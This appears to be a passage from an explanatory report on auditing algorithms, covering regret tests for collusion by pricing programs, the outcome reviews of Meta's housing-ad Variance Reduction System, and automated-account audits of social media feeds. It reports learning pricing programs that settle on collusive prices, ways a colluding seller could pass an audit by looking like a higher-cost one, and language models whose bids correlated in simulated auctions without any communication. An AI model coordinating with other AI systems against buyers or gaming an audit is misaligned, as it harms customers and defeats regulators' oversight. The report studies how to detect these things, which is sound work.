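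Let c be the seller's cost per unit and x_t(p) the amount it would sell in round t at price p, given its rivals' prices in that round. Its profit at that price is

u_t(p) = (p − c) · x_t(p).

If the seller actually charged p_t in rounds 1 to T, its external regret is

max over p of (1/T) Σ [u_t(p) − u_t(p_t)].

This compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Its calibrated regret is

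max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

where σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "whenever you charged 0.66, charge 0.60 instead, and leave the other prices alone". To calculate it, an auditor takes each price in turn, looks only at the rounds in which the seller charged it, finds the best replacement for those rounds and adds up the gains.

The difference matters when sellers have private information. A hotel that charges more on weekdays because business travellers need rooms is not colluding, even if every hotel in the district does the same. Calibrated regret allows for this by treating each price as a sign of what the seller knew when setting it. The seller may vary its prices for any reason, but it has to make good use of the information the variation reveals.

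Hartline, Long and Zhang illustrate this with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither is worth its price. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise "low" buyers, who value both products at 0.5 or less. In the collusive arrangement, seller 2 always charges 0.66, while seller 1 charges low buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

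A quarter of buyers are low. Of these, 40% value seller 1's product at 0.30 or more, so seller 1 sells to 10% of all buyers at a profit of 0.20 each, or 0.020 per round. When both sellers charge the other buyers 0.66, 1 − 0.66² = 56.4% of these buyers value at least one product that highly. The sellers split them, so seller 1 sells to 28.2%. Each 0.01 cut in seller 1's price adds 1 percentage point to this share, so at a price p between 0.50 and 0.66 it sells to a share 0.942 − p.

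| Seller 1's prices, with seller 2 at 0.66 | Profit from low buyers | Profit from other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to low buyers, 0.66 to others (the arrangement) | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 to everyone (the best single price) | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 to low buyers, 0.60 to others | 0.020 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 to low buyers, 0.52 to others | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

Seller 1's external regret is slightly below zero because no single price would have earned more than the arrangement did. In this measure, its profit from low buyers offsets the profit it gives up by not undercutting seller 2. Calibrated regret evaluates the rounds priced at 0.30 separately from those priced at 0.66. The price of 0.30 is already the best one for low buyers, but replacing 0.66 with 0.52 raises profit by 0.019 per round.

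The example has two limits. First, Seller 2 does have external regret, because it earns 0.130 at its fixed price of 0.66 and could have earned 0.138 at 0.57. An authority that tested both sellers would therefore catch Seller 2. Second, Seller 1 would have earned slightly more, about 0.180, if both sellers had competed and it had kept its offer to low buyers.

The 2025 paper gives a stronger reason to prefer calibrated regret. Hartline and colleagues construct a market where demand stays the same and neither seller has private information. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price in a constant fraction of rounds and earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, yet each seller's external regret shrinks to zero. One seller uses a common type of learning rule that favours whichever price has the best total record so far. The other exploits how slowly these totals reflect a change.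 Hartline (2026), in the review article *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that learners with low calibrated regret resist this manipulation because they keep a separate record for each action, so when they switch to a new action they judge it on fresh data.

### Rivals' reactions

Both measures hold the rivals' prices fixed. In the simulated duopoly of Calvano and colleagues, a seller that charged 1.775 and could have earned 0.031 more per period by undercutting has a regret of at least 0.031, whether or not its rival would have retaliated. An auditor therefore does not need to determine whether high prices come from punishment or from a failure to explore, because both produce regret that appears in the records.

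This is also the most contestable part of the proposal, because it treats learning rules that take rivals' reactions into account as a problem, while others might regard them as sensible. A seller that keeps its price high because it expects a price war is maximising its long-run profit. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer said that courts do not punish such pricing partly because they have no workable way to order a firm to ignore how its competitors will probably react. Hartline and colleagues reply, in effect, that such an order is now workable for algorithms, because well-known learning rules achieve low calibrated regret whatever the rivals do.

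A seller can also have high regret because its software is poor. Hartline and colleagues accept that such a seller would fail the test without having colluded, but they consider the burden on sellers small because good software is available. In his review, Hartline adds that nobody could tell from the data whether a seller with a fixed high price is leading its rivals towards higher prices or just doesn't know a better price.

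### Estimating sales at other prices

A log contains sales only at the price the seller charged in each round. To calculate regret, the auditor also needs to know what would have happened at the other prices. The auditor gets this information from the program's randomness. In each round, the program must choose its price by chance and record the probability of every price, the price it drew and the resulting sales.

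Suppose a program charges either 0.60 or 0.66, and it charges 0.60 with probability 0.5 on quiet days and 0.1 on busy days. At 0.60, 20% of customers buy on quiet days and 40% on busy days. If the log covers 1,000 quiet-day customers and 1,000 busy-day customers, the correct average purchase rate at 0.60 is 30%. On average, the program charges 0.60 to 500 quiet-day customers, of whom 100 buy, and to 100 busy-day customers, of whom 40 buy. The raw purchase rate is 140/600, or 23%, which is too low because most of the customers charged 0.60 came on quiet days.

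The audit divides each sale by the probability that the algorithm chose that price. A sale at 0.60 counts as 1/0.5 = 2 on a quiet day and 1/0.1 = 10 on a busy day, and rounds at the other price count as zero. Quiet days contribute 200 and busy days 400, for a total of 600, and 600/2,000 gives the correct 30%.

This works for each round separately. Suppose the seller would sell x units at some price, and charges that price with probability π. The estimate is then x/π with probability π and zero otherwise, so its average is x. This holds even if demand changes, and however rivals behave.

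The method assumes that the logged probabilities are the ones the program used. A seller could invent them afterwards, so Hartline and colleagues suggest a cryptographic commitment. The method also fails for any price with a probability of zero. It becomes unreliable when a probability is very small, because one chance sale at a probability of 0.001 counts as a thousand.

### Passing and failing

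The authority does not know the seller's cost, only a range that it considers plausible. It estimates calibrated regret for every cost in the range and uses the lowest result, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. To this it adds an error margin,

δ = k · p̄ · (1/π + 1) · √(2 ln(2k²/α) / T),

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, π is now the smallest probability that the program gives to any price in any round, and α is the accepted chance of error. (The original formula also covers smallest probabilities that vary from round to round.) If r is the level of regret that the authority is willing to tolerate, the seller passes when

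estimated regret + δ ≤ 2r.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α. A seller whose regret is 2r or more at every plausible cost fails with probability at least 1 − α. The test guarantees nothing for regret between those levels. The margin counts against the seller, so a seller whose log contains too little information fails.

The number of rounds that Hartline and colleagues give as sufficient is

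T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (k p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)².

With exactly this number of rounds, the margin equals r, but the proof in the 2025 paper requires a margin of at most r/2. By the formula for δ, halving the margin takes four times as many rounds.

Even without the factor of four, the formula gives about 665 billion rounds for ten prices up to 1, a tolerated regret of 0.05, a 5% chance of error and a probability of at least 0.001 for every price. A seller with a million customers a day would need about 1,800 years. Raising the minimum probability to 0.01 reduces this to about 6.8 billion rounds, or 19 years. These are worst-case figures, and a test might work with far less data in practice, but nobody has proved that it would. The 2025 paper lists the size of the bound as a limitation and suggests the audit mainly for online markets with very frequent transactions.

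### A seller has to change its program to be auditable

A program that always charges the price it estimates is best cannot pass this test, however competitive that price is, because its log, like that of the shop that stopped making offer A, contains no evidence about the alternatives. Hartline and colleagues therefore describe a modification that works with almost any pricing program. In each round, with probability kπ, the modified program picks one of the k prices at random. Otherwise it charges the price the original would have chosen.

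With ten prices and a minimum probability of 0.001, the program charges a random price in 1% of rounds. These random prices raise regret by at most 0.01 if the highest price is 1, and the program needs about 1% more rounds to learn as much as it would without them. Hartline and colleagues prove this for programs that perform equally well when they miss some rounds at random, and show that learning rules with vanishing regret have this property in the environments they consider.

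More exploration improves the estimates but worsens the seller's behaviour, which limits how much data an authority can demand. A minimum probability of 0.01 would mean random prices in 10% of rounds, and the guarantee would then allow regret to rise by up to 0.1, twice the tolerated level in the example.

The audit thus requires the seller to run a different system from the one it would have chosen. The seller offers some customers random prices so that the authority can measure what other prices would have earned. If rivals' programs learn from the seller's prices, they also learn from the random ones, so the audit may change the market it measures.

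### Prices that the seller never charges

The 2025 refinement no longer requires a program to give every price a positive probability. Hartline and colleagues did not want competitive sellers to fail the audit for habits such as always charging 2.99 instead of 3.00, or avoiding the number 13.

No method can estimate regret correctly for every log that leaves out some prices. Suppose a seller never charges the highest price. In one possible market, nobody would pay it, and in another, it would sell as well as the next price down. The seller's log would be the same in both markets, but its regret would differ.

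The refined audit therefore calculates pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the log. It assumes that raising a price never increases sales, so sales at a price the seller did not use can be at most those at the nearest lower price it did use. The audit assumes they equal that maximum. If a shop charges 2.99 but never 3.00, it can have lost at most one cent per sale by avoiding 3.00, which barely affects the result. For a price below all those the seller used, the audit assumes that every customer would have bought.

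The rest of the test is the same, except that π is now the smallest probability among the prices the program used in a round. Hartline and colleagues prove that the refined audit is at least as permissive as any other method that reliably fails sellers with persistent regret.

Exploration is still necessary in most cases. For example, a seller with a cost of 0.1 that always charges 0.60 and sells to 34% of customers earns 0.17 per round. The auditor has to assume that everyone would have bought at 0.55, for a profit of 0.45, so the seller fails by a wide margin. The refinement helps sellers that avoid a few prices close to ones they use, but it doesn't help sellers whose programs have settled on a single price.

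It also partly avoids the need for recorded probabilities. If a program changes its probabilities slowly, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears in a stretch of the log. The auditor would first have to establish that the probabilities do change slowly, and Hartline and colleagues leave open how to test for that.

### High prices that look like high costs

Giving the seller the benefit of the doubt about its cost creates a loophole. Hartline and colleagues demonstrate it with two Q-learning sellers in the market described above, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The programs chose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95, had no memory of past prices, and explored in 1% of rounds. After a million rounds, they usually settled on 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 earned 0.169 per round instead of 0.159, and seller 2 earned 0.122 instead of 0.114.

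At seller 1's true cost of 0.1, the audit estimated the seller's regret at about 0.012, double the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003. An authority that considered a cost of 0.3 plausible would not have flagged this seller.

Under the demand formula, when seller 2 charges 0.65, seller 1 sells to a share 0.939 − p of buyers at any price p between 0.50 and 0.65. Its profit is (p − c)(0.939 − p), which is highest at p = (c + 0.939)/2. A price of 0.60 is therefore the best response for a seller whose cost is about 0.26. In its sales record, a colluding seller with a cost of 0.1 looks much like an honest one with a cost of 0.26. The programs in this experiment used their true costs but arrived at prices that an honest seller with a higher cost would have chosen.

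The demonstration compares the estimated regret directly with the threshold and leaves out the error margin. With 19 prices and 1% exploration, each price is guaranteed a probability of only about 0.0005. At 95% confidence, the formula then gives a margin of more than 100 after a million rounds, although regret in this market cannot exceed 1. The full test would have failed this seller for lack of data, along with any honest seller that explored as little. Even with plentiful data, the loophole remains, because seller 1's regret vanishes at the inferred cost but not at the true one.

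Hartline and colleagues relate the remedy to two approaches in US competition law. A *per se* rule prohibits a practice without an inquiry into its effects, and they intend the audit as such a rule, so a seller that fails the audit has broken the rule. Under the *rule of reason*, a court examines the purpose, effects and circumstances of a practice. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating a seller's actual costs under this approach, to narrow the range that the audit uses. The authority could also require companies that supply pricing software to log the costs their customers enter. Either remedy gives up part of the audit's original advantage, that the authority could judge a seller from its pricing data without knowing its business.

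### One run of the program, or the program itself

A pass applies to one period in one program's history. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that secretly flips a coin before the first round to choose between running a collusive program and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, and they say it should pass even if the authority knows about the coin. They call their definition of non-collusion consequentialist because it depends on what the program did, not on what it might have done.

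They also prove that data alone cannot support a stricter standard. The regret of the whole algorithm is an average over both results of the coin flip, but the log contains only one of them, however long it is. Ordinary early luck can have the same effect as the coin, as it did in the shops with two offers, so a pass for one copy of a program says little about another copy, or about the same one next year. Hartline and colleagues suggest that programs should have to pass continually, but their test covers a fixed number of rounds, and they leave open how to turn it into a continuing one. (A later section covers statistical methods for continuous monitoring.)

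A reviewer with access to the specification would find the coin at once, and for some learning rules the specification supports a much stronger conclusion. Hartline's review describes a construction by Blum and Mansour that keeps calibrated regret low in any environment. It uses one copy of a simple learning rule for each possible price. The copy for 0.60 searches for the best replacement for 0.60, and the other copies do the same for their own prices.

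In each round, every copy recommends a probability for each price. The construction combines these into final probabilities, which can always be chosen so that the probability of charging a price equals the probability of handing the decision to that price's copy. Each copy then learns from the profits of all prices, multiplied by the probability of handing it the decision. Since each copy does nearly as well as the best replacement for its price, no replacement rule can raise the combined algorithm's profit by much. If every copy has external regret of at most ρ, the combined algorithm has calibrated regret of at most kρ.

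For the simple learning rule, Hartline uses exponential weights, which raises the probability of a price as its accumulated profit grows. After n rounds with profits between 0 and h, the average calibrated regret is then at most

2kh · √(ln k / n).

With ten prices and profits of up to 1, this falls below 0.05 after about 370,000 rounds. That figure assumes the seller learns after each round what every price would have earned. Real sellers usually learn only what the price they charged earned. They can estimate the rest as the auditor does, by sometimes trying other prices and dividing each observed profit by the probability of charging that price, but this slows learning.

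This guarantee follows from the specification alone, as the 30% share does in the shop example, but unlike that share it requires randomness. Hartline proves that for every learning rule without randomness, there is an environment in which its regret does not shrink, because an opponent that can predict each choice can make it the wrong one. A seller with such a guarantee therefore already randomises its prices, though perhaps not enough for the audit.

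The guarantee covers regret only at the cost the seller enters, and it does not ensure low prices. If every seller has vanishing calibrated regret, the record of their prices approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another. If only one seller has vanishing calibrated regret, prices can stay above the competitive level. The 2025 paper cites an example by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues in which another seller keeps prices above that level, and notes that this seller would have high regret and fail an audit. The design guarantee works best when every seller adopts it, and an authority would need some way to check those that have not.

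Chassang and Ortner proposed an intermediate solution in 2023. Sellers would keep their own pricing programs but attach a "pricing wrapper", a monitor that ensures the program and wrapper together have low regret. The authority would then need to review only the wrapper.

### Coordination that leaves each seller's prices unchanged

Many studies of algorithmic collusion, including most simulated duopoly studies, start by testing whether prices are higher than competition would produce. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove that a test of one bidder's price level can completely miss profitable coordination. They study auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so bidders gain when the winning bid is low. In their model, each bidder's bids follow exactly the same distribution as under competition, but when they coordinate, bidders tend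 to bid high in the same rounds and low in the same rounds.

This coordination is enough to harm the auctioneer. If two bidders independently choose bids spread evenly between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3. If their bids are still spread evenly but always equal, the average falls to 1/2, and neither bidder's own record looks any different. A price-level test that wrongly flags 5% of honest bidders will also flag 5% of these coordinated ones, however much data it has. The same is true of any test that uses only one bidder's history, as long as whatever moves the bids together is independent from round to round. An influence that persisted would leave a pattern over time in each bidder's record.

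Such coordination need not involve an agreement. Xu and colleagues had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions without communicating, then removed the part of each bid that the auction's visible features could explain. When the models' randomness was set low, the remaining parts of the bids were slightly correlated (0.053) between two deployments of the same model and almost uncorrelated between different models.

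Regret tests compare a bidder's choices with what other choices would have earned, so the proof of blindness, which applies to price-level tests, does not cover them. Coordination of this kind leaves positive calibrated regret because each bidder could earn more by responding to what its own bid reveals about the other's. The coordinated bidders would therefore fail a sufficiently strict regret test.

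A strict regret threshold would also fail honest bidders if their bids contain random variation that serves no purpose. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, such bidders had more regret than coordinated ones. In one set-up, honest bidders had a regret of about 0.002 per round, and strong coordination removed most of it. A threshold high enough to pass noisy honest bidders would therefore pass the coordinated ones as well. Xu and colleagues checked this across several numbers of bidders and amounts of noise but have not proved it in general. It also depends on the variation in honest bids being noise. If the variation reflects private information that the bidders use well, their regret may be close to zero, and a strict threshold could separate the two groups.

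If an authority compares bidders with each other, any correlation it finds is weak evidence of a conspiracy when many bidders have lawful reasons to behave alike. In data from an auction on the Ethereum blockchain, some of the most closely correlated pairs were single operators bidding under several names, which is legal. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market. On one day of that auction, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators.

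## Meta's housing-ad controller and its outside reviewer

The regret audit for pricing programs is a proposal, but periodic testing of outcomes began in January 2023 for housing ads. A settlement with the US government required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to show every four months that the people who saw these ads resembled, by sex and race, the people who could have seen them.

### The complaint and the settlement

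An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Meta's algorithms decide who in that audience sees the ad. The US housing department charged the company with discrimination in 2019 (Claims Journal, 2022), and the Justice Department sued in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act. The complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms used information related to sex and race to predict which ads would interest which users, according to the Justice Department's January 2023 press release, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The audience that saw a housing ad could therefore differ from the one the advertiser had chosen. ProPublica interviewed advertisers who were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

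Meta denied wrongdoing and settled within days. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and stopped using a tool that helped housing advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it. In January 2023, the parties agreed on numerical targets and on a reviewer, Guidehouse, which Meta had proposed and pays.

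### Variance in one invented ad

An impression is one display of an ad to a user. A group's delivery ratio is its share of an ad's impressions. Its eligible ratio is its share of the impressions that everyone in the target audience received over the previous 30 days, so heavy users count for more. The variance is

½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

summed over the groups. This is not the variance of statistics textbooks but the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. (It is related to statistical parity, which a later section defines.)

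Suppose a landlord advertises a flat to 5,000 men and 5,000 women. Over the previous 30 days, the men received 240 impressions each and the women 360, so men have an eligible ratio of 40%. Meta then shows the ad 2,000 times, 1,040 times to men and 960 times to women. With invented figures for race, the calculation looks like this:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference (points) |
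|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 52% | 12 |
| Women | 60% | 48% | 12 |
| White | 50% | 57% | 7 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 19% | 1 |
| African American | 18% | 12% | 6 |
| Other | 12% | 12% | 0 |

The variance is (12 + 12)/2 = 12% for sex and (7 + 1 + 6 + 0)/2 = 7% for race. The settlement uses thresholds of 10% and 5%, so this ad's variance exceeds both for sex but only the 5% threshold for race.

The weighting matters a good deal. If every eligible person counted equally, men would make up half the audience and the variance for sex would be 2%. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights as impressions of all ads, but Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) describes them as impressions of housing ads only. If Guidehouse's description is right, any earlier skew in the delivery of housing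 ads becomes part of the standard for new ones.

A small group can also lose a large share of its impressions while the variance stays low. In the example, African American users received a third less than their eligible share. If a group accounts for 5% of eligible impressions, an ad that never reaches it can have a variance of 5% and still meet both thresholds.

### Estimated race and added noise

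Users report their own sex, but Meta does not record their race. It estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census statistics to calculate the probability that a person with a given surname and ZIP code belongs to each racial group. Meta assigns a person to a group if the probability for that group exceeds 50% and otherwise treats the person's race as unknown.

Meta's paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), describes how the system counts impressions while an ad runs. The system collects impressions in batches, estimates the racial make-up of each batch, adds random noise to the group counts and then adds the noisy counts to a running total. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can infer about one person from the totals.

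The noise in each batch is independent, so the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of batches. If each batch contains 100 impressions and its noise has a standard deviation of 10, the error after 25 batches is 50, or 2% of 2,500 impressions. After 100 batches it is 100, or 1% of 10,000. The measurement is therefore least reliable for ads with few impressions.

### A controller trained in advance

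When there is room for an ad on a user's screen, Meta runs an auction among the ads that could fill it. The highest total bid wins, where

total bid = advertiser bid × m + quality bid.

The advertiser bid represents what the impression is worth to the advertiser, and Meta usually sets it on the advertiser's behalf. The quality bid represents the user's experience. VRS can change only the multiplier m, which is otherwise 1.

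The controller, a neural network, receives two inputs for each user and ad. The first is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's activity. Meta leaves out inputs that directly contain sex or race or are derived from either. The second input is the direction of the ad's current gap for each group, but not its size. The controller then chooses "adjust up" or "no adjustment". In one version of VRS, "no adjustment" lowers the bid instead of leaving it unchanged.

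Meta trains the controller by reinforcement learning and gives the reward only after a fixed number of impressions. Each impression that goes to an under-served group adds 1, and each one that goes to an over-served group subtracts 1. Women are under-served in the landlord's ad, so if seven of the next ten impressions go to women, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4. The reward does not depend on the size of the gap, the advertiser's costs or the number of different people who see the ad.

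The training data come from a simulator that replays past auction logs and adjusts bids at random. The network learns to assign each impression a value so that the values add up to the reward for the whole group. In effect, it learns to infer from the embedding whether a user belongs to an under-served group. This can work only if the embedding still carries some information associated with sex and race, even though Meta removes the direct inputs.

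Sex and race have separate controllers, and a hand-written rule gives one vote to each. For the landlord's ad, the sex controller would typically vote "adjust up" for a white woman and the race controller would vote "no adjustment". A tie means "no adjustment", which lowers the bid in the version that can lower bids.

| Part of the system | What happens during a campaign |
|---|---|
| Impression counts and the direction of each gap | They change after each batch |
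| Choice of adjustment for a given user | It can change when a gap changes direction or the user's embedding changes |
| User embeddings | A trained model recalculates them daily |
| Controllers' parameters and the voting rule | They stay fixed until Meta retrains or redesigns them |
| Sizes of the upward and downward multipliers | They stay fixed until Meta sets new ones from auction data |

During a campaign, VRS works like the ordinary thermostat in the first section. But a frozen copy of the controllers alone would not determine who sees an ad, because that also depends on rival bids and Meta's other models.

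In Meta's simulation, the version of the controller that could also lower bids cut the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 92% for sex and 68% for race. In a two-week live experiment, the reductions were 76% and 54%. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to the overhead of running the system live and to a simulator that does not reproduce auctions perfectly. An auditor who tested the controller only in this simulator would have overestimated its effect.

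### Five reviews of the outcomes

The settlement's measure of success is coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold. The settlement sets separate coverage targets for ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000, and excludes ads with fewer than 300. The targets rose in three steps during 2023 and then stayed level.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, a case page last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews. After the first, in June 2023, Guidehouse published others under the same title in October 2023, March 2024, June 2024 and October 2024. The table gives coverage in per cent, with the target in brackets:

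| Impressions | Measure and threshold | Jan–Apr 2023 | May–Aug 2023 | Sep–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more | Sex, 10% | 87.6 (80.6) | 93.5 (84.8) | 93.8 (90.2) | 94.2 (90.2) | 93.7 (90.2) |
| 300 or more | Sex, 5% | 78.1 (68.5) | 86.7 (73.4) | 83.8 (78.3) | 84.2 (78.3) | 86.3 (78.3) |
| 300 or more | Race, 10% | 75.6 (69.7) | 80.1 (74.0) | 81.3 (80.1) | 81.4 (80.1) | 83.8 (80.1) |
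| 300 or more | Race, 5% | 52.1 (48.5) | 57.6 (52.6) | 58.8 (56.8) | 59.5 (56.8) | 64.0 (56.8) |
| Over 1,000 | Sex, 10% | 89.7 (82.6) | 94.5 (87.2) | 94.8 (91.7) | 95.5 (91.7) | 95.1 (91.7) |
| Over 1,000 | Sex, 5% | 81.6 (73.2) | 89.1 (79.1) | 86.9 (84.5) | 87.5 (84.5) | 89.0 (84.5) |
| Over 1,000 | Race, 10% | 77.2 (72.2) | 81.0 (76.1) | 82.3 (81.0) | 82.9 (81.0) | 85.5 (81.0) |
| Over 1,000 | Race, 5% | 56.7 (54.3) | 61.6 (57.5) | 63.4 (61.0) | 64.3 (61.0) | 68.8 (61.0) |

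Meta met every target, once by only 1.2 percentage points. In the last of these periods, 36% of ads with at least 300 impressions still had a racial variance above 5%. The 2023 and 2024 figures are not quite comparable because the 2023 calculations covered only ads that started and finished within the period, while the plan for 2024 was to include every ad that finished in it.

### What Guidehouse checked

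For each ad, Guidehouse received a scrambled identifier, the start and end dates, the eligible and delivered impressions for each group, and the variance Meta calculated. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage, and its coverage figures matched Meta's in all 40 comparisons. This shows that Meta applied the formula correctly to its own counts, but not that the counts were right.

Guidehouse tested the counting with invented users instead. It drew surnames and ZIP codes from census data, ran its own version of BISG and compared the results with Meta's. The two versions sorted about 10,000 people into nearly the same groups. The privacy noise had a larger effect. Without it, 96.0% of the invented ads had a racial variance of 10% or less. With it, an average of 85.3% did. For one ad, the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs on the same data.

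On average, then, the noise made the targets harder to meet. Guidehouse later identified two exceptions: when more ads are just above a threshold than just below it, and when many ads have few impressions, because Meta replaces negative noisy counts with zero. It concluded that neither exception affected its verification.

The 50% probability cut-off for assigning race matters even more. In the invented data, coverage at the 10% threshold was 96.0% with the 50% cut-off and no noise, but fell to 59.5% when Guidehouse raised the cut-off to 60%. The drop may differ in size for real ads, but it is far larger than any margin by which Meta met its racial targets. Guidehouse accepted 50% because 50–60% is a reasonable range according to the literature.

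The repeated reviews also exposed faults in the measurement. While investigating the results of a test on invented data, Meta discovered that its software returned too few users when sampling eligible audiences. In late 2023, about 10% of samples contained less than three-quarters of the users requested. Guidehouse estimated that the fault could not have changed the verdict, and Meta replaced the software in January 2024. In the next review, Guidehouse found that Meta had left some housing ads out of the calculation because they also belonged to other categories, such as credit. Meta still met its targets once Guidehouse included them.

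Guidehouse's listed checks do not cover the controller's code, parameters or reward. Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer also ran no test ads, received no cost data and could do little to check the impression counts independently. The settlement entitles the reviewer to any information needed to verify compliance, with the court settling disputes, but compliance means meeting the coverage targets.

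### Objections to the measure

Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the targets without improving anyone's access to housing. For example, Meta could show the landlord's ad another 600 times to women who had already seen it, which would raise women's share to 1,560 of 2,600 impressions, or 60%. Or it could cut the impressions shown to men from 1,040 to 640, so that women received 960 of 1,600, also 60%. Either change would bring the variance to zero without any additional woman seeing the ad.

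Coverage also gives every ad equal weight. Suppose 92 ads have 1,100 impressions each and eight have a million each. If only the 92 smaller ads meet the 10% threshold for sex, coverage is 92%, above the final target of 91.7%, but the eight failing ads account for almost 99% of the impressions. Meta could apply VRS only to small advertisers and still meet the target. The Justice Department says the system operates on all housing ads, so the example shows a weakness in the measure and isn't evidence of what Meta does.

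Imana and colleagues ran pairs of campaigns for the same real-world ads, with and without Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). VRS reduced variance, but the ads reached fewer unique people and cost more per person reached. Splitting an advertiser's budget instead reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost. This paired method needs only an ordinary advertiser's account, so a reviewer could add it to the audit without access to Meta's internal data.

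In 2023 AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, also criticised gaps in the compliance reports, questioned whether VRS would extend to other areas at risk of bias and called for audits fully independent of Meta. Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, but the settlement's targets cover only housing. Using the test in other countries would require another way to estimate race, because BISG depends on US census data.

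A pass for the whole period also does not protect the audience of any particular ad. The final targets allow 19% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions to exceed a racial variance of 10% by any amount. The system can also pass despite a temporary fault. Suppose coverage for sex is normally 95.1%, as it was for these larger ads in mid-2024, and a fault reduces it to 60%. If ads are spread evenly over the period, the fault could last almost 12 days before coverage for the whole four months fell below the 91.7% target.

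### Measuring again after each change

The reason to judge outcomes is that the test still works when the system changes. If Meta retrains or replaces the controllers, if it changes its other ranking models, or if users or advertisers behave differently, the next period's results include the effect. The reviewer does not need to know which of these happened or redo an analysis of the code. For ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage for sex at the 5% threshold fell by about three points between the second and third periods, and the results showed the decline without anyone having to explain it.

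The disadvantage is that each review came out about two months after its period ended, so it could appear almost six months after an affected ad had run. A design review could have identified in advance that the reward leaves out costs and repeated impressions. The outcome test cannot detect this gap because its metric leaves them out too.

Meta's duty to report every four months and keep meeting the December 2023 targets lasted until the settlement ended on June 27, 2026. A pass from 2024 does not show that a controller Meta trains after that date would meet the targets.

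## Social media feeds audited with automated accounts

Guidehouse checked Meta's ad delivery using figures that Meta supplied. Outside researchers who study social media feeds rarely get such figures. Many instead open their own accounts, have a program use each account as a person would, and record what the feed shows. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a survey of methods for regulators, calls this a sock-puppet audit.

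An audit with automated accounts usually has two stages. First the account watches, likes or searches according to a script, which gives the platform a history to respond to. Then the auditor records the recommendations, classifies them by topic or political leaning, and compares accounts with different histories. The auditor has black-box access to the live system, and the script takes the place of the user.

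### The auditor's clicks train the feed

The auditor wants the platform to learn from the account's actions in the first stage but not in the second, when collecting data can also count as feedback. TikTok plays a video as soon as it loads, so an account that scrolls through the feed to record its videos also watches them. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts with assigned political leanings and devised a way to collect recommended videos without triggering "watch" events.

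An account's earlier actions can also affect its later results. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) made their accounts wait 20 minutes after each query, because earlier studies had found that a search influenced later results for about 11 minutes. They also cleared each account's history between runs, after checking on a few topics that this removed the effect of earlier viewing. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cloned TikTok accounts after a shared initial run, so the copies started from the same history.

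These precautions control an account's activity, but its feed can also change because the platform retrains its models, creators upload new videos or an election fills everyone's feed with politics.

### Paired accounts and chance differences

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran accounts in pairs. Both accounts opened TikTok's "For You" feed at the same time and were set to watch 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. The control account treated every video alike. The personalised account did one thing differently, such as liking videos on certain topics or watching them for longer. A change to the platform during the test would affect both accounts, so it should largely cancel out when the auditor compares them.

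One of their measures was popularity. As a feed adapts to a user's tastes it tends to show more obscure videos, so the average play count should fall further for the account that gives feedback. The table shows the change in average play count from the first 125 videos to the last 125:

| What the personalised account did | Personalised | Control | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −67% | −18% | −49 |
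| Liked according to set interests or creators | −64% | −66% | +2 |
| Watched random videos for longer | −2% | −38% | +35 |
| Watched videos on set interests for longer | −70% | −64% | −5 |

In the second row, the measure fell by 64% for accounts that liked videos and by 66% for control accounts, which liked nothing, so the 64% fall is not good evidence that liking videos narrows the feed. The first row seems to show an effect of 49 points, but that is barely larger than the 48-point difference between the control accounts in the first two rows, which followed identical instructions.

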